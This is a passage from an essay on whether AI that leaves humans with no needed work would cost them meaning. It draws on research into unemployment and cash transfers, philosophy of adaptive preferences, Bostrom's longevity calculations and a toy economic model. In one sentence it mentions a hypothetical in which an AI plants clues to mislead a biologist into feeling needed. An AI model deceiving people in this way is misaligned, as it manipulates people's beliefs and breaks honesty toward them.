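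In July 2026 Shin played three games against KataGo for a prize that included a car. He had a two-stone handicap, so he placed two stones before the machine placed its first. The American Go teacher Nate Morse, in an interview with Lantz, put this advantage at about 18 points and said that another program, FineArt, wins around 90% of its games against professionals with the same handicap. 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) reports that KataGo's third move in the first game so unsettled Shin that he wanted to ask for a restart. He lost that game, then won the next two, the last by 11.5 points.

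The organisers had made things somewhat easier for him. KataGo couldn't calculate during his turns, and Morse thinks it wasn't using the settings that make it play more aggressively when it gives a handicap. The sponsors plan to repeat the match every year and adjust the difficulty to suit the best human. That purpose is artificial, but it isn't empty, because people wanted to know how close a human could get to the machine and only a human could show them.

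### Why Lee Sedol stopped

Lee retired in November 2019. He told a South Korean news agency that because of AI "I'm not at the top, even if I become the number one" (CNN, 2019). According to Futurism, he also retired because he had left the Korean professional league in a dispute over how it handled money, and his nationality kept him out of the Chinese and Japanese leagues.

In 2024 Lee gave The New York Times a different reason from the one he gave in 2019. He had regarded Go as an art, an extension of the player's own personality, and after losing to AlphaGo he "could no longer enjoy the game". Taken alone, the 2019 remark sounds like a complaint about status, but Ke Jie already ranked above Lee when Lee played AlphaGo, and Lee had gone on playing.

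He gave his fullest explanation in August 2026, in a Korean interview with 연 (2026), *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생... 결국 답은 나만의 생각과 실력*. He had expected to advance the technique of Go, show other players a way forward and inspire people by doing so. Once everyone had to follow AI and try to understand it, he could no longer do that, and the work lost its meaning for him. He said that art shouldn't have a correct answer, but that players had begun to study from what was in effect an answer sheet.

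Danaher and Nyholm open their paper on the achievement gap with Lee's retirement. His own account suggests that he had lost the chance to find things other players needed him to find, rather than achievement in Bradford's sense. Beating another person at Go was as hard in 2019 as it had been in 2015, and he could still have tried to win titles. Aaronson said something similar about theorems, but Lee's field has a devoted audience and no practical use.

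Lee also told the interviewer that he considers it a great honour to have been the first to face AlphaGo. He said he would play it again if he could go back, but would prepare better.

He jokes that he was the first person to lose a job to AI. He had already founded a chain of Go schools for children, and since retiring he has written books, designed board games, given lectures and taught at a university. He hadn't expected to do some of these things and finds value in trying them, but seven years on he says he is still looking for his main occupation. So even with wealth, fame and plenty of interesting work, he has not fully replaced what he lost. This is only one man's account, however, and he is explaining his decision years later. His older brother, also a professional, was just as shocked by the defeat but kept playing.

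### Losing a job

People who lose ordinary jobs usually have less money and fewer offers than Lee. The classic study of them is *Marienthal* (1933), by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel. Marienthal was an Austrian village of about 1,500 people whose textile factory closed at the start of the Depression. The researchers collected household budgets and diaries, talked to families, and timed people as they walked down the main street.

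The villagers had far more free time than before but did less with it. The local library stopped charging for loans, yet borrowing fell by about half between 1929 and 1931. The men walked slowly and kept stopping. When they filled in time sheets, they could hardly say what they had done that day. The women, many of whom had also lost factory jobs, walked faster. They still had to feed and clothe a family on very little, and Jahoda and her colleagues described them as unpaid rather than unemployed.

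Being needed may have protected the women to some extent, but many of them said they would rather be back at the factory, and not only for the wages. The whole village was also poor, and some people went hungry. Poverty alone can make people listless, and a successful transition to advanced AI would prevent that part of the villagers' misery.

Jahoda spent much of her later career working out what the villagers had lost besides pay. In *Employment and Unemployment* (1982) she argued that a job gives people a timetable, regular contact with people outside the family, a share in purposes larger than their own, a recognised place in society, and a reason to be active. Even people who dislike their jobs get all this, because they have to turn up. Of these benefits, only the shared purpose comes close to being needed by other people. A choir that rehearsed every weekday could provide much of the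 rest, if its members kept coming without having to.

Later research leaves little doubt that unemployment is bad for people. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser, in *Unemployment Impairs Mental Health* (2009), combined 237 studies that compared people with and without jobs. The unemployed had worse mental health by about half a standard deviation, and 34% of them had psychological problems, compared with 16% of people in work. Studies that followed the same people over time found that their mental health got worse when they lost a job and better when they found one, so job loss caused by poor mental health doesn't explain the whole difference.

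Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter found in 2009 that losing a job significantly raises a worker's risk of dying. In her *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, the economist Ioana Marinescu takes this as a sign that being without a job is itself bad for people, contrary to the simplest economic models, which treat work as a burden that wages make up for. But the workers in that study were long-serving men in Pennsylvania who also lost a good deal of income, often for many years. The result is therefore better evidence of the harm of losing a good job when only worse ones are available than of the harm of not working.

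A hopeful finding for a world without work comes from people who move from unemployment to retirement. *Changing Identity* (2014), by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb, used a long-running German survey in which the same people rate their satisfaction with life every year. When people with jobs retired, their satisfaction hardly changed. When unemployed people retired, it rose markedly, although they had no more to do than before. The researchers concluded that it rose because they now belonged to a group that society doesn't expect to work.

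If that is right, much of the pain of unemployment comes from failing to meet an expectation, and it could fade once nobody was expected to work. The retired people may also have been relieved to stop applying for jobs. But retirement has a meaning that a life without work from the age of 20 would lack. A retired electrician has usually spent decades being useful and can think of the pension as earned. Electricians are also still needed, and some of the younger ones may call for advice. No survey has covered a country where people never worked at all.

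People may need only a little paid work to get most of its mental health benefit. In *A Shorter Working Week for Everyone* (2019), Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues used a survey that followed some 70,000 British adults. When people without jobs took paid work for eight hours a week or less, their risk of mental health problems fell by about 30% on average, and longer hours brought no clear further gain. Participants weren't assigned their hours at random, and those who found a job may already have been recovering. Even so, the study suggests that a society with little necessary work left could benefit a lot from sharing it.

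### Having money without needing to work

Lottery winners seem like a natural test of life without necessary work, since chance decides who wins. An early and much-quoted study by Philip Brickman and colleagues (1978) found that 22 winners were not significantly happier than their neighbours, but the sample was so small that a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish players five to 22 years after their draws. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect showed no sign of fading after a decade. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were much smaller.

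Money can evidently improve people's lives for a long time. But most lottery winners kept working, so those who said they were satisfied mostly had both money and work. In an earlier study of Swedish lotteries, Cesarini, Lindqvist and two colleagues found that winners' yearly earnings fell by only about 1% of the prize, or roughly $1,100 a year for someone who won $100,000. Perhaps most prizes were too small to live on, or perhaps people liked their jobs.

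In the largest recent American trial of unconditional cash, the research group OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Eva Vivalt and colleagues, 2024) found that the people given $1,000 worked one to two fewer hours a week than the comparison group and spent more time on leisure. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Sarah Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that the larger payments reduced stress and improved mental health in the first year, but these gains had disappeared by the second.

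Marinescu cites the health results as a reason to doubt that replacing people's wages would make up for the happiness and sense of meaning their jobs gave them. The results do count against the idea that cash alone is enough. But $1,000 a month was too little to live on, and everyone knew the payments would end, so the recipients still needed to work and their lives were only slightly easier than before.

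An experiment in Bangladesh comes much closer to separating work from money. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam, Erin Kelley, Gregory Lane and Fatima Zahra recruited 745 Rohingya refugees in camps where there was very little to do. They offered some of them paid work, gave others about the same amount of money each week without work, and gave a third group neither. The paid work improved people's psychological well-being, especially among men, but the money alone didn't. Of those who had the work, 66% said they would do it temporarily without pay.

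This is the strongest evidence that work can be good for people apart from the money, but it doesn't show what about the work helped. The refugees had a reason to get up, someone to report to, and a task that somebody wanted done. A football league might have provided the first two. Their lives in the camp were also so restricted that almost any activity might have been a relief, whereas people in a successful transition would be free to travel, study and see their friends.

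Marinescu is also interested in a puzzle that Betsey Stevenson found in international surveys. People in richer countries are more satisfied with their lives, but fewer of them say that their lives have meaning or purpose. Satisfaction and meaning therefore don't always rise together, and a survey of satisfaction could miss what Lee says he lost. The pattern doesn't show that wealth destroys meaning, since countries also differ in religion, family size and much else.

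No survey could settle whether something valuable is gone, because people can misjudge their own lives. The eel biologist misled by an AI's planted clues would report a strong sense of purpose, but she would be wrong to think she had been needed. A gloomy pensioner might wrongly think that a useful life had been wasted. The surveys are good evidence about how people would feel, which matters a great deal, but Lederman and his critics disagree about more than people's feelings.

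Marinescu thinks that attitude matters more than the work. Her example is Hirayama, the hero of Wim Wenders's film *Perfect Days*, who cleans public toilets in Tokyo with great care, photographs trees and helps a lost child. She argues that his life is meaningful because he appreciates ordinary things and feels that he is serving others, not because of anything about the job. But the toilets do need cleaning, and people use them. If a machine cleaned them again every night, Hirayama could still appreciate the trees, but he would find it harder to feel that his work served anyone.

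### What people give up for work that matters

If scientists accept lower wages in order to do science, they must value something about it besides money. Scott Stern tested this in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by looking at biologists who had received several job offers and comparing the offers made to the same person. Comparing salaries across different people would have been misleading, because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. Stern found that firms that let their scientists do and publish their own research offered roughly a fifth to a quarter less.

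That is a large sum to give up, and not every scientist would. For *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (2014), Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach asked PhD students how much extra pay they would want for a job that didn't let them publish. They reported that the amount varied widely and that some students put little value on publishing. Scientists who do accept lower pay so they can publish may have several reasons. Publishing makes it easier to get an academic job later and brings credit for being first. A company scientist who develops a secret drug may be needed more than one who publishes a minor paper. Stern's result is therefore better evidence that scientists value research and recognition than that they value being needed.

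Laboratory experiments can hold the career benefits fixed. In *Man's Search for Meaning* (2008), Dan Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Dražen Prelec paid students to build Lego figures, with slightly less pay for each successive figure. In one group, the finished figures stayed on the desk. In the other, the experimenter took each figure apart while the student built the next. Both groups were paid at the same rates, but the first built an average of 10.6 figures before stopping and the second built 7.2.

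Nobody needed any of the figures, including the ones on the desk. People seem to mind seeing their work undone, but to be fairly content otherwise. The hospital volunteer with the towels might likewise be happy for years if she never found out about the machine.

In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2013), Dana Chandler and Adam Kapelner tested whether people work differently when they think their work might help someone. They hired about 2,500 people online to mark points on medical images. They told some that they were labelling tumour cells to help medical researchers, and told others nothing about the purpose. The first group were more likely to take the job and marked more images, though not more accurately. The effect was modest, and the task took only minutes, so the study is limited evidence about how a sense of being useful affects people over a career.

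### Working alongside AI

Only a few experiments have tested how using AI affects people's motivation. One of the larger ones, *Human-Generative AI Collaboration Enhances Task Performance but Undermines Human's Intrinsic Motivation* (Suqing Wu and colleagues, 2025), reports four online studies with more than 3,500 participants. People did a short office task, such as writing an email or thinking up ideas, either with an AI chatbot or alone. They then did a different task alone.

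The chatbot helped people do the first task better, but they did no better than the others on the second. Those who had used it also felt, on average, about 11% less motivated and about 20% more bored during the second task. The researchers suggest that the AI had taken over the most interesting part of the first task, but it is just as possible that working alone felt slow after working with help.

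The second explanation would make the effect less worrying, since the effect might wear off or disappear if people kept using the chatbot. But it would be little comfort to the PhD student whose lemma ChatGPT proved, because getting the answer itself hurt. No experiment has yet given people months to care about a problem before letting a machine solve it.

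## Whether the loss ends with the generation that lives through the change

Everyone in those studies, from the Austrian villagers to the Rohingya refugees, grew up in a world that needed people to work, but someone born in 2060 may not. If being unnecessary hurts only because people learn as children to expect to be needed, the loss could end with those now alive, but if people want to be needed however they are raised, their great-grandchildren will feel it too.

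### The dialects of Val Camonica

Lederman spent the first summer after ChatGPT's release with his in-laws in Sellero, a village in the Italian Alps. Chestnuts were once such a staple there that people in nearby Paspardo call a street lined with chestnut trees Bread Street. The valley's dialects have separate words for chestnuts that are boiled, dried on a grate, or dried and then seasoned and boiled. On the walk from Sellero to the summer pastures, each stretch of a hundred yards or so has its own name. But young people no longer speak the dialect. Some buy their chestnuts in a shop, and they drive up to the pastures too fast to name the places they pass.

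Lederman thinks it is reasonable to grieve for the dialects. Yet the young don't wish that more people had to stay and speak them, and even the old don't want to go back fifty years to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal. He expects to grieve for the loss of needed work in much the same way. He was trained to produce knowledge, not merely to acquire it, and his parents taught him to take pride in answering real needs. He thinks a future without needed work could be far better overall and still be the end of his way of life.

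He doesn't expect his children's generation to have this problem, because they will know how to live in the new world. Replying to readers, he called his reaction personal grief and said it might only reflect the current state of one culture. Speed makes the problem worse for people who live through the change. His in-laws' generation got used to the washing machine and the dishwasher one at a time, whereas AI might bring a century of such changes in five years.

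This is convincing about grief but less so about loss. Lederman also holds that meeting other people's needs is good in itself. If he is right, a child born into a world without needs misses out on that good, even if she never grieves for it. So on his view, the grief may end with his generation while part of the loss continues, even if other goods make up for it.

The comparison with dialects may also understate the loss. A child in Sellero who never learns the dialect learns Italian instead, and can joke, argue and tell stories in it. The comparison holds if friendship, study and games can do for people what useful work did, but if they can't, losing that work is more like growing up without a language.

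### Attachments that take decades to form

Many writers respond to worries about work by pointing out that people can find meaning elsewhere. Scripter quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, whose list of other sources includes sports, hobbies, families, clubs and religious groups. Danaher adds that some of these may be better sources of meaning than a job. The economist Daniel Susskind calls work "the new opium" and suspects that people find meaning in it mainly because they spend so much of their lives there. If people spent their days on something else, they might find meaning in that.

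Scripter accepts that the link between work and meaning depends on circumstances. But he thinks this counts against the reassuring reply, because people alive today grew up in circumstances that linked the two.

Part of Scripter's argument is that in a society where most people still have jobs, someone without one loses more than a way to spend the day. He cites Tae Wan Kim and Alan Scheller-Wolf, who argue that jobs give people the organisation and technology they need to contribute on any significant scale. An engineer laid off by a water company can still care about clean water, but she can no longer run a treatment plant. Her neighbours may also see a steady job as proof that someone is respectable. Scripter also cites the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who attribute the rise in "deaths of despair" in the United States more to the loss of meaning, pride and community that followed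 job losses than to lost pay.

Scripter calls meaning "thick" because it comes from relationships to people and activities that build up over a life. On a "thin" view, only a person's present attitude matters, and that could in principle change overnight. Scripter draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who held that certain long-term projects give people a reason to go on living. He also draws on philosophers who locate meaning in the descriptions under which people value themselves, such as "nurse" or "father".

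Take a truck driver who loves life on the road, and suppose trucks begin to drive themselves. Singing in a local choir may be as good a source of meaning as driving was. But she has spent 25 years becoming someone to whom the road matters, and she can't simply decide to care about singing. Scripter calls this the accessibility problem. He thinks the habits and self-image that let people find meaning in one activity may make it harder to find meaning in another.

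He calls the sudden loss of a source of meaning in someone's life a "meaning whack". He calls the loss of a whole kind of source, such as a skill or a role, a "meaning wipe". If one haulage firm suddenly sacks the driver, she suffers a whack, but another firm may hire her. If trucking instead dies out over forty years, the role disappears, but most drivers can finish their careers. If self-driving trucks took over in two years, they would cause both a whack and a wipe, leaving her little time to adapt and nothing similar to move to.

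Scripter limits his claim to the transitional period, when many people have lost their roles and many others have not. He does not address what life would be like once nobody needed to work. He also grants that some people will adapt easily and others will build new identities, though this may take years and a few may never manage it.

His argument explains why a monthly payment and a list of hobbies might not console the driver. But it doesn't depend on anyone having needed her. She would lose just as much if the country moved its freight to the railways, and a football fan whose club closed after forty years might suffer similarly, though nobody needed him in the stands. They lose an attachment, and their children can become attached to something else. If this were the only loss, a slow enough transition could avoid most of it by letting people finish their careers while the young grew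 up with other interests.

### Grandchildren with nothing to do

A slow transition would not help in another case. Suppose your grandchildren are born into a world with something like a genie, which can answer any question and make anything that physics allows. They have good friends, never fall ill, and have never lost a career. But they are born with a need to do work that matters, and there isn't any. It seems cruel to bring children into such a world if we could have prevented it, and the same would be true of their children.

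Whether the case is realistic depends on whether people are born with such a need. John Maynard Keynes, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), suggested that they are. He thought evolution had shaped people's deepest instincts for the struggle for subsistence, and he dreaded that ordinary people might have to discard those instincts within a few decades if growing wealth ended that struggle. "For many ages to come", he wrote, everybody would need some work to be contented. He proposed sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts.

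In the same essay, though, Keynes blamed training, which had taught people "to strive and not to enjoy". Within a generation, a society can change how it trains children but not their instincts. His main example doesn't show whether training or instinct was responsible. He described well-off wives in England and America who no longer had to cook and clean, could find nothing more amusing to do, and had nervous breakdowns. But many employers at the time made women resign when they married. These wives may have suffered because there was plenty of useful work they weren't allowed to do, a problem the grandchildren wouldn't have.

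Comparing people with different upbringings would give better evidence. If the need is natural, it should appear in cultures with very different attitudes to work and in families that have been rich for generations, but if it is taught, it should be weaker wherever adults don't teach it.

*Evidence for a Developmental Shift in the Motivation Underlying Helping in Early Childhood* (2023), a study by Robert Hepach and colleagues, bears on the question more directly. The researchers let children either help someone or watch another person help, then measured how upright the children's posture was as a sign of how pleased they were. Two-year-olds seemed equally pleased either way, but five-year-olds seemed more pleased when they had helped, especially if they had an audience.

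Children therefore seem to care that other people get help before they want to be the one who helps. This is some evidence that they learn to want this, partly because they want others to think well of them. But posture is a rough measure of pleasure, and a trait can appear late without being learned, as adult teeth do.

Finding out whether the wish to be needed is natural or learned would help to predict how much the grandchildren of those who live through the change would suffer, but it wouldn't show whether being needed is good for them. The desire for revenge may well be natural, but few people think a peaceful world wrongs anyone by leaving it unsatisfied. Reading has to be taught, yet a child whose parents made sure she never wanted to read has missed something.

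### The fox and the grapes

If the desire to work is taught, adults could stop teaching it. Hammerton reports that Bostrom thinks a world without jobs should develop a leisure culture, which would educate people to thrive on things such as hobbies, art, nature and conversation. Cholbi (2018) gives a reason to support this in *The Desire For Work As An Adaptive Preference*. He argues that governments should give people's desire to work less weight than their other desires, because unfair conditions produced it.

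The idea of adaptive preferences comes from the philosopher Jon Elster, who illustrated it with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Cholbi sees nothing wrong with the fox walking away. Someone whose favourite coffee shop closes should stop planning to go there. The fox's mistake is to change his mind about the grapes, which he has never tasted. Similarly, women in a sexist society that keeps them out of universities may come to feel that higher education isn't for them. A government that took their lack of interest at face value would be using one injustice to excuse another.

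Cholbi thinks the desire to work resembles theirs. Most people have to work, often for poor pay and under intrusive bosses, and their culture makes any other life hard to imagine. As evidence, he points out that people rate work as a whole more highly than its parts. In a 2008 American survey, 51% said they were satisfied with their jobs, but fewer than half were very satisfied with any of six aspects of them.

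"Satisfied" is an easier standard to meet than "very satisfied", so the comparison is weaker than it looks. The six aspects (hours, training, health benefits, pensions, retirement age and income) also don't cover whether the job helps anyone. People may rate their work more highly than these aspects of it because they like being useful. Cholbi's remedies, which include a shorter working week and earlier retirement, could still be good, since they would make people less dependent on jobs without requiring them to stop caring about being useful.

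The grandchildren may also be like the fox in the fable. If so, when they grow up in the genie's world and say they have never wanted anyone to need them, their contentment is poor evidence that they lack nothing. But Cholbi's account requires unjust conditions, and nobody would be treating the grandchildren unjustly if work had run out because everyone was well. Doubting other people's contentment can also be arrogant. Many disabled people have had strangers tell them that they can't really be as happy as they say.

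The usual reply to such arguments is that every culture shapes what people want. A farmer's daughter may grow up wanting land, or a mathematician's daughter wanting theorems. If being shaped by a culture were enough to discredit a desire, it would discredit the wish to be needed as well as the grandchildren's indifference to it. Mill thought we should compare two pleasures by asking people who knew both. By that test, the best judges would be the generation that lived through the change, since only they would have known both worlds. But if Scripter is right, they would find it hard to judge fairly, because they would have spent decades becoming attached to one of those worlds.

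Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, looks instead at how a desire changes. He argues that adaptive preferences threaten autonomy because they come from influences the person isn't aware of. By contrast, a mathematician who knows that AI will prove the big theorems first might deliberately train herself to care less about being first. Colburn calls this character planning, and thinks it can make people more autonomous. A newborn can't do this, so somebody else will always shape a child's first desires.

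### Changing the desire directly

Technology may eventually offer a quicker way than education to keep later generations from feeling the loss. *Utopic Nightmares*, an online essay, imagined editing boredom out of people's lives, and a reply, *Against Against Boredom*, explained its author's moral objection to that. Someone could likewise propose editing out the wish to be needed, so that people never felt the lack of work.

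The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas opposed choosing children's genetic traits for non-medical reasons, and *What is the Habermasian Perspective on New Genetic Technologies?* defends a version of his argument that doing so would undermine their autonomy. Habermas thought children could challenge their upbringing but not the genes chosen for them. For example, a teenager whose parents pushed her to play the piano can ask them why, and can give it up.

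Critics reply that parents have always shaped their children without asking, and that genes rarely determine what a person does with her life. Upbringing can also be harsher than genetic editing. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, nurses give babies electric shocks to make them hate books and flowers. The most important question seems to be whether the child could later come to want something else. An edit that only weakened her wish to be needed might leave her freer than a school that made the wish unthinkable.

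*Complex Novelty* quotes an extreme case of direct alteration from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer, a character whose software gives him a new passion at random intervals, has made 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Before that he loved mathematics and proved several new results in group theory, and it didn't trouble him that no other mathematician would ever know. Bostrom uses Peer to show that people could stop feeling bored even if what they did was still boring.

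Many readers will feel that something has gone wrong with Peer's life, perhaps only because table legs are so trivial or his passions arrive at random. It is harder to object to people who love music, studying and each other, but don't want to be needed.

If later generations no longer wish to be needed, whether their lives still lack something depends on what kind of wish it is. A widow who took a pill to stop missing her husband would feel better but would still have lost him, whereas a smoker who took a pill to stop craving cigarettes would lose nothing by never smoking again. The wish to be needed seems to resemble both. A father's wish for his daughter to need him is partly love, and a pill that removed it might diminish their relationship even if neither of them noticed. A surgeon's wish for strangers to depend on her may be closer to a craving.

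An ideal edit might therefore keep the two-year-old's concern that people get help and remove the five-year-old's wish to be the one who gives it. Nobody knows how to do that, and it isn't clear that the two motives can be separated in an adult who is sitting up with a sick child.

The philosopher David Enoch distinguishes two parts of autonomy, non-alienation (living in line with what you care about most) and sovereignty (having the final say over your own life). The grandchildren might not be able to have both. If they were edited before birth, they would live in line with what they cared about, but other people would have chosen those concerns for them. Without editing, they would keep a wish that nobody had altered, but the world could never satisfy it.

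Parents could leave the wish alone and let their children choose as adults whether to keep it or remove it, as a kind of character planning. But all the children would first spend perhaps 18 years with a need that no one could meet.

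## How the losses can be weighed against solved problems

Those same children might never lose a parent to cancer. Anyone who asks whether their world is better than ours has to weigh that against a need nobody can meet, and it isn't obvious how to compare the two. It's easier to start with the gains, because people have at least tried to count them.

### How large the gains could be

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that about 61 million people died in 2023. A cause was reported for only about a third of those deaths, according to WHO's *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (2026), so totals for particular diseases depend heavily on modelling. Scimex's *Heart-related diseases caused 1-in-3 deaths globally in 2023* reports 19.2 million deaths from cardiovascular disease that year, up from 13.1 million in 1990. CIDRAP's *Fragile progress on global public health under threat*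 reports that the three deadliest communicable diseases together killed an estimated 2.47 million people in 2024.

Many of these deaths could be prevented without any new discovery. WHO links 1.4 million deaths in 2019 to inadequate water, sanitation and hygiene, which people have known how to fix for more than a century. Bringing clean water to every village would take nothing away from scientists, so those deaths are no reason for them to give up their role as problem-solvers. But existing treatments often only delay heart disease, cancer and dementia, and curing them probably requires new discoveries.

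In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guesses that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He expects it to eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's and perhaps double the human lifespan.

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck. Some discoveries also come much later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He concludes that a much larger number of talented researchers, human or not, could make such discoveries at least ten times as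 fast.

He doesn't expect a hundredfold increase, because cells take days to grow, animal experiments take months, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Clinical trials are slow too, but he blames much of the delay on drugs that barely work, because researchers have to test them on huge numbers of people to detect any benefit. The mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 worked so well that regulators approved them in nine months.

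Amodei runs a company that sells AI, and he calls his predictions guesses. The same few scientists may keep making discoveries because early success brings them money and good students, which weakens one of his arguments. But the CRISPR example is persuasive, and AI has since found similar overlooked connections in mathematics. If he is right about the pace, a cure that people would find in thirty years could arrive in about three.

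Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers a much larger gain. He supposes that rejuvenation medicine keeps everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live another 1,400 years on average, compared with about 40 for the average person alive today.

Bostrom uses these figures to ask how great a risk of AI killing everyone would be worth taking. He compares developing superintelligence to having dangerous surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and calculates that, if life expectancy is all that matters, the risk is worth taking unless it is above 97%. In a successful transition AI doesn't kill everyone, but his model can also be used to calculate how much worse each year of life could become before a longer life was worse overall than a shorter one.

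Life would have to become a great deal worse for people to lose overall. Since 1,400 years is 35 times as long as 40, a year in the new world would have to be worth less than one thirty-fifth, or about 3%, of a year now. Hardly anyone thinks that being needed accounts for 97% of what makes life good.

This result depends heavily on how much weight distant years get, because most of the gain lies centuries away. Bostrom also considers people who care less about those years. At his medium discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for only about a twentieth as much as this one, and the threshold rises from 3% to about 56%. If medicine added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 67% without discounting and 85% with it. In that last case, someone who thought that losing all needed work would make each year a fifth less valuable should turn the bargain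 down, because the remaining 80% is below the threshold.

Bostrom cites evidence that people care a lot about staying alive even when life is hard. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Relatives and others who had to decide for them underestimated this reluctance. The patients were comparing months of life with health, though, and might have felt differently about purpose.

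### Who would gain most

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have the most to gain from an early transition, because they have less to lose and many will die before a later one. The case for curing diseases quickly is even stronger if we also think that helping the worst off matters more than giving the same help to people who are doing well.

Most of the people who have complained most about losing their role do not urgently need the problems solved. The early-career mathematicians who answered the MIT students' survey had real worries, but few of them were likely to die in the next ten years. A 71-year-old man with heart failure has a much more urgent interest in whether someone repairs his heart than in who discovers how. Many people have both concerns. A postdoc who dreads being unnecessary may have a mother with Parkinson's disease and want AI to find a treatment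 soon.

Some people doubt that the old have so much to gain. They think it is sad to die at 30, but that someone who has reached 70 has already had a full life. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and rejects it. He thinks people who see little value in more years are imagining the illness, loneliness and pain that old age often brings now. Even on the full-cup view, a cure would be worth a lot to the young. About 4.7 million children under five died in 2023.

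Bostrom's calculation covers only the length and quality of existing people's own lives. Many people also want to live in a world they understand, or want humanity to go on making its own history. By his figures, most individuals would probably be far better off, but those figures don't include the loss of either.

### A model in which people want their work to matter

Economists can easily include enjoyment of work in a model, but they have no standard way to include the wish for work to make a difference. An economist tried to do this in a toy model posted online in August 2026, and used it to ask whether AI could make people worse off even if everything went well.

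Capital, meaning machines, buildings and computers, has two uses in the model. It can produce things by itself, or it can equip human workers. Total output is

Y = A × K₁ + K₂^a × L^(1−a)

where K₁ is the automated capital, K₂ is the capital that people work with, and L is labour. The letter A stands for how productive full automation is, and it rises as AI improves. The second part of the formula, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, makes people and equipment depend on each other. Doubling both doubles what they produce, but doubling only one raises it by less.

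In the model, everyone receives an equal share of all output, so nobody is poor because a machine took their job. The model measures how much work matters by labour's marginal product, which is how much output rises when people do a little more work.

Suppose, for example, that each worker has four units of capital and a is one half. Before any automation, each worker produces √4, or 2. Labour's marginal product is half of that, so mattering is 1. Another unit of capital adds 0.25 when a person works with it, so nobody will automate anything until A is higher than 0.25.

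Once A passes 0.25, owners start to move capital from workers to automation. As workers lose capital, each unit they still have becomes more productive, and owners stop when capital earns the same in both uses. Each worker is left with 1/(4A²) units of capital. Consumption per person is then 4A + 1/(4A), and mattering is 1/(4A). At A = 1, people consume 4.25 each, more than twice as much as before, but their work matters a quarter as much.

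Whether they are better off depends on how easily consumption can make up for mattering. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, s. Utility, the model's measure of how well off people are, is

U = [w × c^r + (1−w) × m^r]^(1/r), with r = 1 − 1/s

where c is consumption, m is mattering and w is the weight on consumption. Someone with 3 of each scores 3. The table gives the results for an elasticity of 2, where consumption replaces mattering fairly easily, and for 0.5, where it doesn't.

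| A | Consumption | Mattering | Utility, s = 2, equal weights | Utility, s = 0.5, equal weights | Utility, s = 0.5, w = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 1.46 | 1.33 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 4.25 | 0.25 | 1.64 | 0.47 | 2.36 |
| 10 | about 40 | 0.025 | 10.5 | 0.05 | 0.49 |

With an elasticity of 2, greater wealth eventually makes up for people's work mattering less. At A = 10, their work hardly matters, but they have so much else that they are about seven times as well off as at the start, and utility keeps rising as AI improves.

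With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, people would be best off with no automation. At these values, utility can never exceed twice mattering, however much people consume. When mattering has fallen to 0.25, even infinite wealth could raise utility only to 0.5, far below the 1.33 they started with.

The third case keeps the low elasticity but gives consumption 95% of the weight. People gain at first from being richer, then lose more than they gain as their work stops mattering. The best point is very close to A = 1. They remain better off than they were without automation until A reaches about 2.1, by which time they consume more than four times as much as at the start. (Whether anyone could hold AI at the best level is another matter.)

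Utility also dips at first in all three cases, even when people eventually gain a great deal. The first unit of capital to leave the workers earns no more than it did before, so total output doesn't rise, but the workers immediately have less equipment. With an elasticity of 2, utility falls from 1.46 to about 1.30 and doesn't recover until A is about 0.77.

Lederman and the hardline pessimists disagree about whether anything can make up for the end of needed work. In the model, this is a disagreement about the size of the elasticity. Lederman is closer to the first case, and the pessimists are closer to the second. Nobody has measured the elasticity, so the model can't be used to tell who is right.

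Surveys give only rough clues. *What is Work For?* (2026) reports that a third of the workers it covered get a sense of purpose, learning or contribution to society from their jobs, and that another 17% value recognition and prestige. Neither income nor occupation clearly predicts who values work for reasons other than money. These findings are a reason to doubt that a monthly payment would compensate everyone. But people can learn a lot without anyone needing them, so the share who would mind being unnecessary could be well below a third.

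*Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) finds that the link between work and meaning is much less clear than people often suppose, and varies among today's workers and over time. If so, no single elasticity is right for everyone, and the same level of AI could be wonderful for a bored call-centre worker but miserable for a surgeon.

### Why the model can't settle it

Marginal product is a poor measure of whether work matters. A farm labourer in 1400 produced far less per hour than an office worker does today, yet an extra hour of work at harvest could determine whether a family had food in March. A nurse's marginal product falls when her hospital hires a second nurse, but her own patients may need her as much as before.

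It is also odd that, in the model, work stops mattering because workers contribute less once owners have moved their equipment elsewhere. That might describe a factory, but it doesn't describe mathematics. Scott Aaronson's theorems matter less to him because a machine could prove them first, not because he has less equipment than he had in 2025.

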